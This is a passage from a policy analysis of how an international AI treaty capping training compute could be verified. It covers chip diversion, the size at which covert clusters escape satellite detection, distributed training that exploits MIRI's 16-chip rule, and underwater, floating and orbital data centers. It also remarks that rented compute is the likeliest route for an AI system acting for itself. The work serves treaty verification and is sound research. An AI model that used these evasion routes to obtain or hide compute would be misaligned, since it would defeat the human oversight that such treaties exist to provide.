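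Renting chips costs much less than buying them, and OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their compute this way. The owner of the chips can cut a customer off, so an actor under a ban would need a provider that was in a permissive state or didn't understand what it was hosting. Renting is also the most plausible way for an AI system acting for itself to start getting compute, because it would never have to take delivery of hardware.

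Diversion could supply a small group with enough chips to break a strict treaty. Several of the alleged schemes on Epoch AI's list involved 1,600 to 10,000 chips, and 2,900 H100s are enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A cluster for 10^27 FLOP would take about twice as many H100-equivalents as the largest alleged scheme. That scheme relied on a tolerant market in China and still led to indictments.

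Only a state could realistically produce its own chips, and China is the only country outside the American-led supply chain that makes AI chips in quantity. Any other state that wanted to host a forbidden training run would have to import chips or already have them when the ban began.

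## How large a cluster could stay undetected

Someone who has enough chips must still house, power and cool them throughout the training run. Open research suggests that outsiders would probably notice a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents if its owner did nothing to hide it, and probably wouldn't notice one with a few hundred. A covert cluster is a group of AI chips whose owner hides their existence or use from the authority that should monitor them. Covert clusters are a much bigger problem for a treaty with a low compute threshold than for one with a high threshold.

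### What sensors can see

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a large data center needs outdoor equipment to get rid of it. That equipment is the most useful sign to look for in satellite images. Epoch AI's researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and use these to estimate how much power a site draws, according to TechSpot. The estimates are rough, and Epoch AI warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that a site's actual cooling capacity can be as little as half or as much as double the model's estimate.

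Satellites can also show a data center under construction. A working data center may stand out in infrared images because it stays at about the same temperature all day. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that images can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and they think some would pass for ordinary industrial buildings. A satellite search therefore produces a list of suspicious sites that somebody has to check.

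Recognizing a data center in an image is also easier than knowing where to look. Epoch AI finds candidates through news, rumors and existing databases, then confirms the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. It admits that this method can miss obscure sites, especially those below 100 MW. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites in its catalog hold about 15% of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for very large sites, so a government that searched for sites of all sizes would find more.

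Drones and manned aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side. But they need access to the airspace, and a state hiding a cluster would refuse it.

Electricity records can also help reveal a data center, because it draws nearly the same power at all hours, whereas most businesses use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW. The method also requires the electricity company's cooperation, and it misses sites that generate their own power.

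The remaining sensors help little in a wide search. Chips exchange most of their training data inside the building, so network traffic outside it reveals little. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even underground, but somebody has to place them near a site already under suspicion. Ground sensors might still matter a good deal, because underground and disguised sites on land are more likely hiding places than the seabed, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

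### What documents and people can reveal

A data center also leaves a trail of permits, invoices and deliveries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so their suppliers could help reveal a hidden one. Smaller sites need fewer purchases and fewer staff, so they leave less of a trail.

Informants could expose a site that no sensor would detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) ranks whistleblowers first among eight ways to uncover covert projects. Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and cash rewards. He models the rewards on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

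Governments could also track the specialists. Scher estimates that the people who matter for frontier AI development number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough that an agency could follow their hiring and inspectors could interview many of them. He speculates that if a treaty made the work a crime, the total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level.

Tracking specialists will probably become less useful over time. A group that follows a published recipe needs few people who could have invented it. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, and Scher expects them to do a substantial share, perhaps all, by the time a treaty takes effect. Copies of an AI system are harder to find than human researchers. The experiments before a large training run would not necessarily reveal it either. About half the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer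 than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

Inspectors could settle many doubts if they could visit any site they suspected. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such inspections at short notice, and the host state may not refuse them. No member has ever requested one, so a similar clause in an AI treaty might not lead to many inspections.

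### How visibility changes with size

Koopmanschap and Barten consider three sizes of facility. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW. It could fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A row of cooling towers would look odd beside a building that small, since only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

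A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW and can use air-cooled chillers, which are long metal boxes on the roof or beside the building. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. It draws about 100 kW, as many mid-sized businesses do.

The number of places to check also rises quickly as cluster size falls. A 2023 estimate, probably too low, put the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These figures exclude other buildings that a small cluster could be mistaken for.

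The best evidence for a boundary near 10 MW comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The annotation for one of the smallest describes it as a small university cluster.

Four sites are too few to establish where the boundary lies. The program missed every site below 10 MW, but the largest of these had only 3.2 MW, so the real boundary could be at 4 MW. Finding every site above 10 MW also doesn't show how often the program raises false alarms, which would matter in a search of a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

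Everything so far assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult. They don't test detection against real concealment, and they admit that the uncertainty is large. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) states more confidently that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data center because it uses too much space and power. The two positions are compatible if "frontier-scale" means several hundred thousand chips, as it does in late 2026.

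### Hidden clusters and the treaty thresholds

The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach the total training compute that four treaty drafts would ban. The times are for H100s at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, as before. The second column assumes no concealment.

| H100-equivalents | How it looks from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP (MIRI draft) | Time to 10^25 FLOP (Al Ramiah) | Time to 10^27 FLOP (Miotti, Aguirre) |
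|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A container with air conditioning | 290 days | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | A hotel or supermarket | 29 days | 290 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A large data center | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A cluster too small for satellites to pick out could break the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP within a month. Even the container could do it in less than a year. The limit of 10^25 is not much safer, because 1,000 chips could reach it in under ten months. Enforcers of either limit would have to rely on informants and records of where the chips went, since satellite images would help little.

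A limit of 10^27 FLOP is much harder to break in secret. A cluster at the edge of visibility would need eight years to reach it, or four with 8-bit training. Reaching it in one year, even with 8-bit training, would take about 40,000 H100s. These would draw 50 to 60 MW, at least five times the power above which Clymer's program found every site. The owner would have to hide them during construction and training. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule this out, but it would be a far harder project than the container.

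A lower compute limit in a treaty would cover more of the models that might be dangerous, but would make violations easier to miss. A higher limit would also protect less as algorithms improve. At the recent pace of progress, a capability that now takes 290,000 H100s for 100 days to train will take 10,000 H100s for the same time in two to six years. To keep covering that capability, a treaty that began with a limit of 10^27 FLOP would then have to lower it into the range where detection is unreliable.

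More efficient chips also make a cluster harder to detect, because outsiders can observe its power use and heat but not its computation. Ten megawatts can run roughly 7,000 H100s, including their servers and cooling. With the newer chips at OpenAI's Abilene site, the same power can run the equivalent of about 12,000 H100s, though that figure excludes cooling.

### What intelligence agencies could add

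Governments can probably find more than these estimates suggest. Open-source researchers use commercial satellite images and public documents, while an intelligence agency can also intercept messages, recruit informants, trace payments and check one source against another. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the smallest detectable cluster depends on what agencies can achieve by combining these methods, which is hard to estimate from public information. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allowed parties to monitor each other in this way and forbade interference, and an AI treaty could do the same.

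Scher compares finding secret AI projects to finding secret weapons programs, and thinks AI projects would be harder to find because only their chips and data centers have a noticeable physical footprint. He cites the British government's 2004 inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction for how agencies searched for weapons programs. That inquiry followed the failure to find such weapons in Iraq, which shows that agencies can also be confident that a program exists when it doesn't.

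The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a joint US-Chinese regime to control AI, called Plan A, and estimated how much compute China could hide from the United States. According to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A* that quotes the estimate, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation" if it began to divert chips a year before the agreement. This 80% confidence interval assumes that both sides act competently. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, in a future with far more chips than today, and does not account for later detection.

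The same percentages of today's roughly 60 million H100-equivalents would be 60,000 to 840,000. A cluster of 840,000 could reach 10^27 FLOP in about five weeks, but the estimate covers all diverted compute, which need not be in one place. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents the estimate as a plan to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and the remaining 1.5% is close to the pessimistic end of the interval. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

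If the estimate is even roughly right, China is an exception to the finding that a 10^27 limit would be hard to break in secret. It has its own chips and a year to prepare, and it can tell its officials not to look. A company or a billionaire has none of these advantages. Even under this estimate, a rival could strongly suspect China without having proof, and how it would respond is a political question.

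Better intelligence would probably make the most difference for clusters of 1,000 to 100,000 chips, which leave signs that open methods don't reliably detect. At 100 chips, the physical signs are so ordinary that even a very good satellite would reveal little, and an agency would need a tip.

### Why slow links limit training

An actor might try to avoid detection through decentralised training, with the chips spread over many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between companies that link several of their own large clusters and communities that train over the internet. Linking large clusters does little to hide a run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites, an average of more than 800 MW per site.

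Small sites are harder to detect, but the connections between them are slow. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips in normal training update one another several times per second. Each update can involve every weight in the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that one update for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights) would take about eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Training needs about 235,000 updates, so the run would take about 5,000 years.

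Researchers have found ways to train a model across several sites with much less communication. The best known is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps, up to 500 in the original experiments. The sites then combine their changes, and each continues from the result. This cuts traffic up to 500-fold with little loss of performance. The sites can cut traffic further by sending only the largest changes or by sending changes at lower precision. They can also keep training while the data travels.

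But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and more so as sites join. Going from one site to eight is about equivalent to losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI extrapolates that a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. Each site also needs enough memory for the whole model, unless several sites split it, which increases the traffic between them.

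### The largest public runs

At the end of 2025, the largest models trained from scratch over the internet were Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, Pluralis Research's 8B Protocol Model and Nous Research's Consilience 40B. Each took between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP to train, about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls Consilience the largest distributed run of its kind up to then.

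Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, appeared in 2026. According to *ImportAI 449*, about 20 participants trained it with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the run took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP. That is no larger than the top of the 2025 range, but the engineering was impressive. Rahman reports that the chips were computing 94.5% of the time, and that the participants compressed their updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality.

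None of these runs reached 10^24 FLOP, though a run about twice as large as Covenant-72B would have. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long, because decentralised projects would struggle to find enough chips. It compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer network for simulating proteins, which at its peak could have performed 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. It also makes a more generous comparison with Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data center capable of 3×10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from these cases that the largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but will probably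 not catch up with the frontier this decade.

Volunteer computing networks could break a strict treaty well before they could match a frontier training run. A network the size of Folding@home would exceed both the 10^24 and the 10^25 limits with at most one-fiftieth of the compute of a current frontier run. It would have to recruit participants in public, so a government would know about it, but there would be no single building to close, and the participants might live in dozens of countries.

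*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. That is possible, but in addition to better compression, somebody would have to assemble several hundred thousand chips in small groups, and a secret project could not ask the public for them.

### Scattered networks and the 16-chip rule

Under MIRI's treaty draft, the 16-H100 limit on unregistered clusters applies to the combined total of chips that share a site, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how an evader could exploit a gap in this rule by keeping many small groups of chips, each below the limit and connected only by ordinary internet. The draft forbids these groups from training a model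 together, but an inspector who found one would see a legal number of chips and might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger cluster.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate how large a training run such a network could support. It assumes connections of 100 megabits per second, at most 16 H100-equivalents per site, and up to two years of training. The table gives the cheapest arrangement for each of four targets, before any change to the rule. "Effective compute" accounts for the losses from scattering the chips. The last column also accounts for small sites often forcing the developer to train a smaller model than would be best.

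| Effective compute (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Single-cluster run of equal quality (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3×10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4×10^24 |
| 3.8×10^25 (as for Llama 3) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2×10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10^25 |

Two small sites are therefore enough to break the draft's limit. (The simulator allows slightly more than 10^24 in that case, which is why the last column is higher than the first.) These figures come from a model that extrapolates from smaller experiments, and Rahman says he usually chose pessimistic assumptions about performance at larger scales. The first two rows seem fairly reliable, since about 20 sites trained Covenant-72B, but nobody has run anything like the 4,706-site network.

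At that scale, scattering the chips is wasteful. The network would contain about 75,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in under six weeks if they were in one well-connected cluster. The network would cost $3.8 billion and produce a model about as good as one from a single-cluster training run the size of GPT-4's. A project with that much money would have good reason to risk building one large site instead.

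MIRI proposes to close the gap with a limit on memory, because some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100s have about the computing power of 16 H100s but more than three times the memory, so they can hold a larger model. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. If the fivefold increase held for the Llama 3 row, which uses A100s, the number of sites would rise from 625 to about 3,100.

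The change doesn't affect the bottom of the table, because the two sites that reach 10^24 FLOP have 16 H100s each, which is exactly the permitted amount of memory.

MIRI also relies on governments locating most existing chips when the treaty begins and then being able to inspect suspicious sites. Informants would be the greatest danger to a large network. According to the post, technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and it would be impossible for all of them to keep quiet. Rahman's later figures suggest that a few thousand sites would be enough for most purposes, but the argument still holds at that number. It fails for two sites with 32 chips between them, because a handful of people could look after both.

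The most promising defense against very small networks is to know where every chip is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that tracking chips from one owner to the next would still work if a developer split the training among small clusters. But the records would have to be almost perfect. Even at the low end of MIRI's guess, governments would miss 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a scattered network needs only 32 of them to pass 10^24 FLOP within two years.

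## What could be built at sea

Someone who expected inspectors to find a cluster on land might put it in or on the sea. Engineers have run servers underwater since 2015, and several companies now plan floating data centers big enough for serious AI work. But nearly all of these projects are in some state's waters, and the few designs meant for the open ocean are still small.

### Whose waters

A seabed capsule is a sealed vessel full of servers, connected to shore by a cable that carries power and data. The capsules that have worked so far were all close to land. The newest site, near Shanghai, is little more than 10 km out, well inside the territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast. A state has nearly the same powers there as on land. Even if a capsule were farther out, the state where its cable comes ashore could switch off the power.

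Barges and platforms moored in rivers, ports or coastal waters are just as easy for a government to reach. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) reports that the American company DeepGreen applied for federal permits just to study seabed sites off Maine and Alaska. When the startup NetworkOcean planned to lower a test capsule into San Francisco Bay for one hour, two California agencies pointed out that it lacked permits.

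A free-floating site has no cable or mooring, so it could leave territorial waters. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, however, a coastal state can claim an exclusive economic zone of up to 200 nautical miles (370 km), where it controls most installations and the production of energy from water and wind. A wave-powered data center would therefore probably need the state's permission anywhere in that zone. On the high seas, farther out, a ship is mainly subject to the laws of its flag state.

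### What companies have built and announced

Microsoft's Project Natick was the first underwater data center. Its main test put 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, with a total power of 240 kW and no AI chips. The servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land, perhaps because the capsule held dry nitrogen and nobody bumped into the equipment. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. *AI's land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean* (Kshetri, 2026) says Microsoft gave no reason, but outside analysts suspect permits and the difficulty of upgrading sealed machines.

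Only the Chinese company Highlander, through its subsidiary HiCloud, runs underwater data centers commercially. It has two modules off the island of Hainan, each with about 400 servers, and hopes eventually to have 100 modules with a combined speed of 2×10^18 operations per second. If that speed is measured at 16-bit precision, it matches only about 2,000 H100s.

HiCloud's $226 million Shanghai site, which is partly underwater, began commercial operation in May 2026 and gets more than 95% of its power from an offshore wind farm. It was running at 2.3 MW that month. The 24 MW capacity given in Ammon News' *World's first wind-powered underwater datacentre starts operating in China* (2026) is the plan for the finished site.

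The floating projects are larger, but most of them exist only on paper. The South Korean shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries and the Dallas developer Mousterian are designing 50 MW units for a river in Texas. The first should go online in 2028, but the project still has no tenant (Giella, *Texas may get world's largest floating data center*, 2026). It could consist of two units (Slashdot, *Samsung Heavy Aims For World's First Large Floating Data Center*, 2026). Samsung also has approval in principle for a 200 MW design, which means that a ship certification body, known as a classification society, sees no basic obstacle to it.

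Other designs are also for sheltered water. Bureau Veritas' *Seatrium's Floating Data Center* describes a 30 MW barge with no engine that would be tied to a jetty. The Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines wants to moor a data center ship in port. It would be a 73 MW ship launching in 2027, according to a Tom's Hardware headline reproduced in PulseAugur's *Samsung Heavy Industries to launch floating AI data centers*.

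Two companies are seriously pursuing data centers on the open ocean. Panthalassa, in Oregon, builds steel buoys about 85 meters long, called nodes. As a node bobs, waves force water up a tube into a reservoir, and the water drives a turbine on its way out. A node can generate up to 1 MW and would send its data through satellites such as Starlink, according to Latitude Media's *Are Thiel-funded floating data centers enough to make wave energy pencil?* (2026). The prototypes that Panthalassa launched in 2021 and 2024 carried no data center equipment, but its next model, Ocean-3, is due to launch off the coast of Washington State with AI chips aboard. The latest funding round values the company at nearly $2 billion, according to Turoczy's *Portland's Panthalassa raises $250M more for wave powered data centers* (2026).

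The Scottish company Mocean Energy has tested a wave generator that produced about 10 kW. It now aims to build nodes of 500 kW, clusters of up to 100 MW and a total of 1 GW within five years. That total is 100,000 times the output of its trial unit, so the five-year timeline deserves little weight.

### From megawatts to training compute

The table converts power into training compute at about 1.4 kW per H100 and at 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent for newer chips like those at OpenAI's Abilene site. The second figure excludes cooling, but that matters little at sea, since cooling used only 3% of the power in Natick's first test. The compute figures are generous, since they are for a site that uses all its power for a single training run at 40% utilization.

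| Site | Power | H100s | FLOP in 100 days (H100s) | FLOP in 100 days (newer chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Panthalassa node at full output | 1 MW | 700 | 2.5×10^24 | 4.3×10^24 |
| Shanghai, May 2026 | 2.3 MW | 1,600 | 5.7×10^24 | 9.9×10^24 |
| Shanghai, finished | 24 MW | 17,000 | 5.9×10^25 | 1.0×10^26 |
| Two Samsung units in Texas | 100 MW | 71,000 | 2.5×10^26 | 4.3×10^26 |
| Samsung's larger design | 200 MW | 140,000 | 4.9×10^26 | 8.6×10^26 |

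With H100s, the Shanghai site at its May power could pass the strictest proposed treaty limit, 10^24 FLOP, in 18 days. It would need about 175 times as much power to reach 10^27 FLOP, the low end of a current frontier run, in 100 days. The finished site would be 10 to 17 times too small for the same run.

HiCloud hasn't disclosed which chips it uses at Shanghai. The site's 2.3 MW is spread over 192 racks, which gives each about 12 kW, roughly enough for one server with eight H100s. Racks built for the newest AI chips draw around ten times as much power, so ordinary servers may well make up much of the equipment.

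### Could 100,000 chips train underwater?

The most careful study of the question is *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, by James Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser. They imagine a state that secretly puts 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed for a large training run. Even this cluster would need about 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP.

Power and cooling would be relatively easy to supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that the cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW, including servers and network switches. Existing submarine cables carry a gigawatt or more, and cold seawater would provide most of the cooling. At 2 MW per capsule, which is more than anyone has verifiably run underwater, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

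Connecting the chips is harder. A reference design for just 8,192 chips uses 292 switches, with precisely arranged cables between them. Copper cables work only up to about 3 meters, and the usual short-range optical links up to about 50. Even the smallest capsule field would be about 130 meters across, so many links would need longer-range optics. According to the study, someone willing to pay could solve these problems.

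The main obstacle is repair. Technicians in a large cluster constantly reseat optical connectors, clean dust off fibers and replace failed parts, and Meta's Llama 3 training run still stopped about every three hours with technicians on hand. Nobody can open a sealed capsule on the seabed, so a failed part stays out of service until a ship raises the whole capsule. Subsea Cloud, a company that sells such capsules, says it can do this in 4 to 16 hours, though nobody has independently confirmed this. The low failure rate of Microsoft's Natick test capsule is only mildly encouraging, because the capsule had no AI chips and its dry nitrogen atmosphere doesn't prevent faults in optical links.

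An operator could instead install many spare chips and links and route around the failures. As a rough estimate, if hardware faults came at the same rate as in Meta's Llama 3 run and the operator abandoned an entire eight-chip server at each one, about a quarter of the chips would be lost after 100 days and more than half after 290. This overstates the losses from most faults, since many servers work again after a restart, but understates the losses from a failed switch, which can cut off many servers at once. A short run without repairs therefore looks expensive but possible, and a run long enough to reach 10^27 FLOP looks much worse. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced state that cared more about secrecy than about cost or speed could manage it.

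### Finding a cluster on the seabed

Once the cluster was running, a thermal satellite would probably miss it. The study estimates how much the water would warm as it flowed past:

warming = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × cluster width × depth of mixing)

A 200 MW cluster that is 100 meters wide and spreads its heat through 10 meters of water would warm the water by only 0.3 °C in a current of 0.17 meters per second. Sea temperatures naturally vary by about that much, and coastal currents are usually faster. In nearly still water, a similar calculation gives a warming of 0.7 to 2.4 °C, so a quiet cove or a lake would be a poor hiding place, although construction there would be easier.

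Listening works slightly better. The cluster's transformers would hum steadily at 100 or 120 Hz, and a floating microphone could pick this up from roughly 5 to 20 km away. The American network that tracks submarines over hundreds of kilometers relies on a layer of deep water that carries sound unusually far, so it would work much less well near a shallow coast. Monitors would probably have to place their microphones inside the host's territorial sea, at some risk, and they would also hear the same hum from wind farms, ships and pumping stations. To confirm that the source was a cluster, they would need something like an underwater drone with sonar, which an alert host could detect.

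Cameras and radar can't detect a capsule 35 meters down, but they can detect the ships and shipyards involved in building it. The study counts about 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables that such a cluster needs. It assumes that a similar number of shipyards could make the capsules. Satellites can watch these ships and shipyards, and a ship that turns off its tracking signal attracts attention, but this only helps if somebody is watching at the time. A state that laid its cable before the treaty, or passed it off as part of a wind farm, might avoid detection, at least until repair ships kept returning to the same spot.

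Teague and colleagues think a state would do better to hide the chips in a mine or an ordinary-looking factory than on the seabed. On land, equipment can arrive in normal trucks, workers don't attract attention, and a technician can walk up to a broken server. They acknowledge that a finished site may be easier to find on land, but they expect this to matter less than how conspicuous construction at sea would be. They put no probability on either risk, so the comparison is a judgment, and it holds only if somebody is watching the shipyards.

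### What a ship on the high seas would depend on

A ship with its own generators could train a model without an outside power supply. At 50% efficiency, generating 100 MW takes about 350 tonnes of liquefied natural gas a day. A 100-day run would need 35,000 tonnes, about half of what a large gas carrier holds. Samsung's 50 MW design can run on fuel cells that use this gas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro*. The gas would still have to come from a terminal in some country, whose government could block the loading. Nuclear power would remove that problem for years at a time. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, but only a few navies have them.

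Cutting a ship's satellite connection would end remote operation and any service to customers, but not necessarily a training run with engineers aboard, because chips in a single hull can train together over their own cables. It would stop a fleet of unmanned wave-powered nodes from training together, since they could exchange updates only by satellite. Starlink belongs to SpaceX, an American company that has to obey American courts. Mocean's chief executive says the company's units would be "basically invisible" from land, but a satellite operator would still know roughly where each terminal was.

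Crew, food and spare parts come through ports, and a port state can detain a ship or turn it away. Insurers and most ports also expect a certificate from a classification society, which can withdraw it. Samsung and the server maker Supermicro are still testing whether AI servers run reliably afloat. A Japanese group led by the shipping company NYK chose to start in port for similar reasons. MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026) lists access, telecommunications and independent power as significant challenges farther out.

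The flag is the other weak point, since the flag state can order the ship to stop, or remove it from the register, which would open it to boarding. A ship also can't be hidden the way a disguised factory can. Its main protection would be a flag state willing to resist pressure, but that would not stop sabotage. Explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea in 2022, and investigators found it hard to establish who was responsible.

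### What an offshore site could reach by 2030

The scale will depend on the site's power and the efficiency of its chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by about 1.6× a year. Progress from the H100 to the chips at Abilene was slower, so the ranges below assume that chips in 2030 will have two to four times the performance per watt of Abilene's. The power figures are rough guesses based on the projects above.

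| Kind of site | Power in 2030 | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed capsules with a cable to shore | 5–25 MW | 4×10^25 to 4×10^26 |
| Moored in a river, port or coastal waters | 50–200 MW | 4×10^26 to 3.5×10^27 |
| Free-floating on the high seas | 1–50 MW | 9×10^24 to 9×10^26 |

The upper figure for seabed capsules is about the size of the finished Shanghai site, though a great power could build more if it accepted the costs that Teague and colleagues describe. The range for moored sites runs from one Samsung unit to the 200 MW design. It excludes promoters' larger promises, such as the 1.5 GW in TechRadar's *Samsung showcases massive floating data center ship model*. The range for the high seas runs from a single wave-powered node to a ship with a Samsung-sized data center and its own power supply, which no company has announced. Many nodes together could have more power than such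 a ship, but slow satellite links would waste much of it in training.

Any of these sites could exceed a treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP, and most could exceed one of 10^25. Only a moored site is likely to reach 10^27 in 100 days, and by then a run of that size will probably no longer be at the frontier. Even if the compute used in frontier runs doubled each year, instead of growing fivefold as it has since 2020, a frontier run at the end of 2030 would take at least 1.6×10^28 FLOP, more than four times what the largest moored site in the table could do.

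## What could be built in orbit

A solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth, and its operator doesn't have to wait for a grid connection. Several companies therefore want to put AI chips in space, and the United States has licensed one of them to fly up to a million data center satellites. The hardware flown so far is tiny. A large orbital data center would depend on much cheaper launches, and it would be better suited to inference than to training a frontier model.

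### What has flown

In 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a 60 kg test satellite carrying one Nvidia H100. At 40% utilization, that chip would need about 80 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the strictest limit in the treaty drafts. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites, which have run Alibaba's language model Qwen3, according to Forethought. This was inference, which is weak evidence about whether the satellites could train a model.

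Larger projects are at the planning stage. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to fly satellites carrying its own AI chips (TPUs). Nvidia followed in March 2026 with a computing module designed for space.

### The Starmind license

SpaceX has by far the biggest plan. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorized SpaceX's Starmind constellation of up to a million satellites, at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 km. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 meters long (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) lists the deadlines: one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040.

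The FCC granted only part of the application. It accepted SpaceX's plan for disposing of dead satellites below 600 km, but SpaceX must file a final debris plan before using the four of six altitude bands that start at 686 km or higher. This gap is serious because SpaceX's own layout puts nearly all the satellites above 600 km (Canales, 2026, *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*).

The license is also weak evidence that SpaceX will build the fleet. The FCC didn't require a bond, which SpaceX would forfeit if it didn't build the fleet, and declined to judge whether orbital data centers make commercial sense. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, though he used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the application. SpaceX has warned investors that its orbital AI plans are unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed*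 (2026).

The conditions that GeekRadar describes concern radio frequencies, debris and deadlines, not what the satellites compute. SpaceX must report twice a year how many of its satellites are in orbit, so the US government will at least know the size of the fleet.

### The cost of a gigawatt

Forethought's model, published in May 2026, compares the cost of running a gigawatt of computing for five years on Earth and in orbit. The computing hardware costs the same in every case, so the differences come from power, cooling, buildings, staff and launch.

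| Site | Launch cost per kg | Five-year cost per GW |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | – | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, own solar and gas power | – | $36.8 billion |
| Earth, own solar power and batteries | – | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, conservative case | $250 | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, median case | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, optimistic case | $50 | $30.3 billion |

The median case also assumes that engineers can make the equipment 17% lighter than equipment used on Earth, and the optimistic case assumes 54%. Even the optimistic case costs only about a fifth less than a grid-connected site, because the chips are so expensive wherever they are.

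Launches now cost about $1,500 per kilogram. What that would mean for a gigawatt depends on how much the equipment weighs, and one of Forethought's scenarios allows a rough estimate. It has 1,095 launches putting 4 GW into orbit, and a reusable Starship, SpaceX's giant new rocket, should carry about 150 tonnes:

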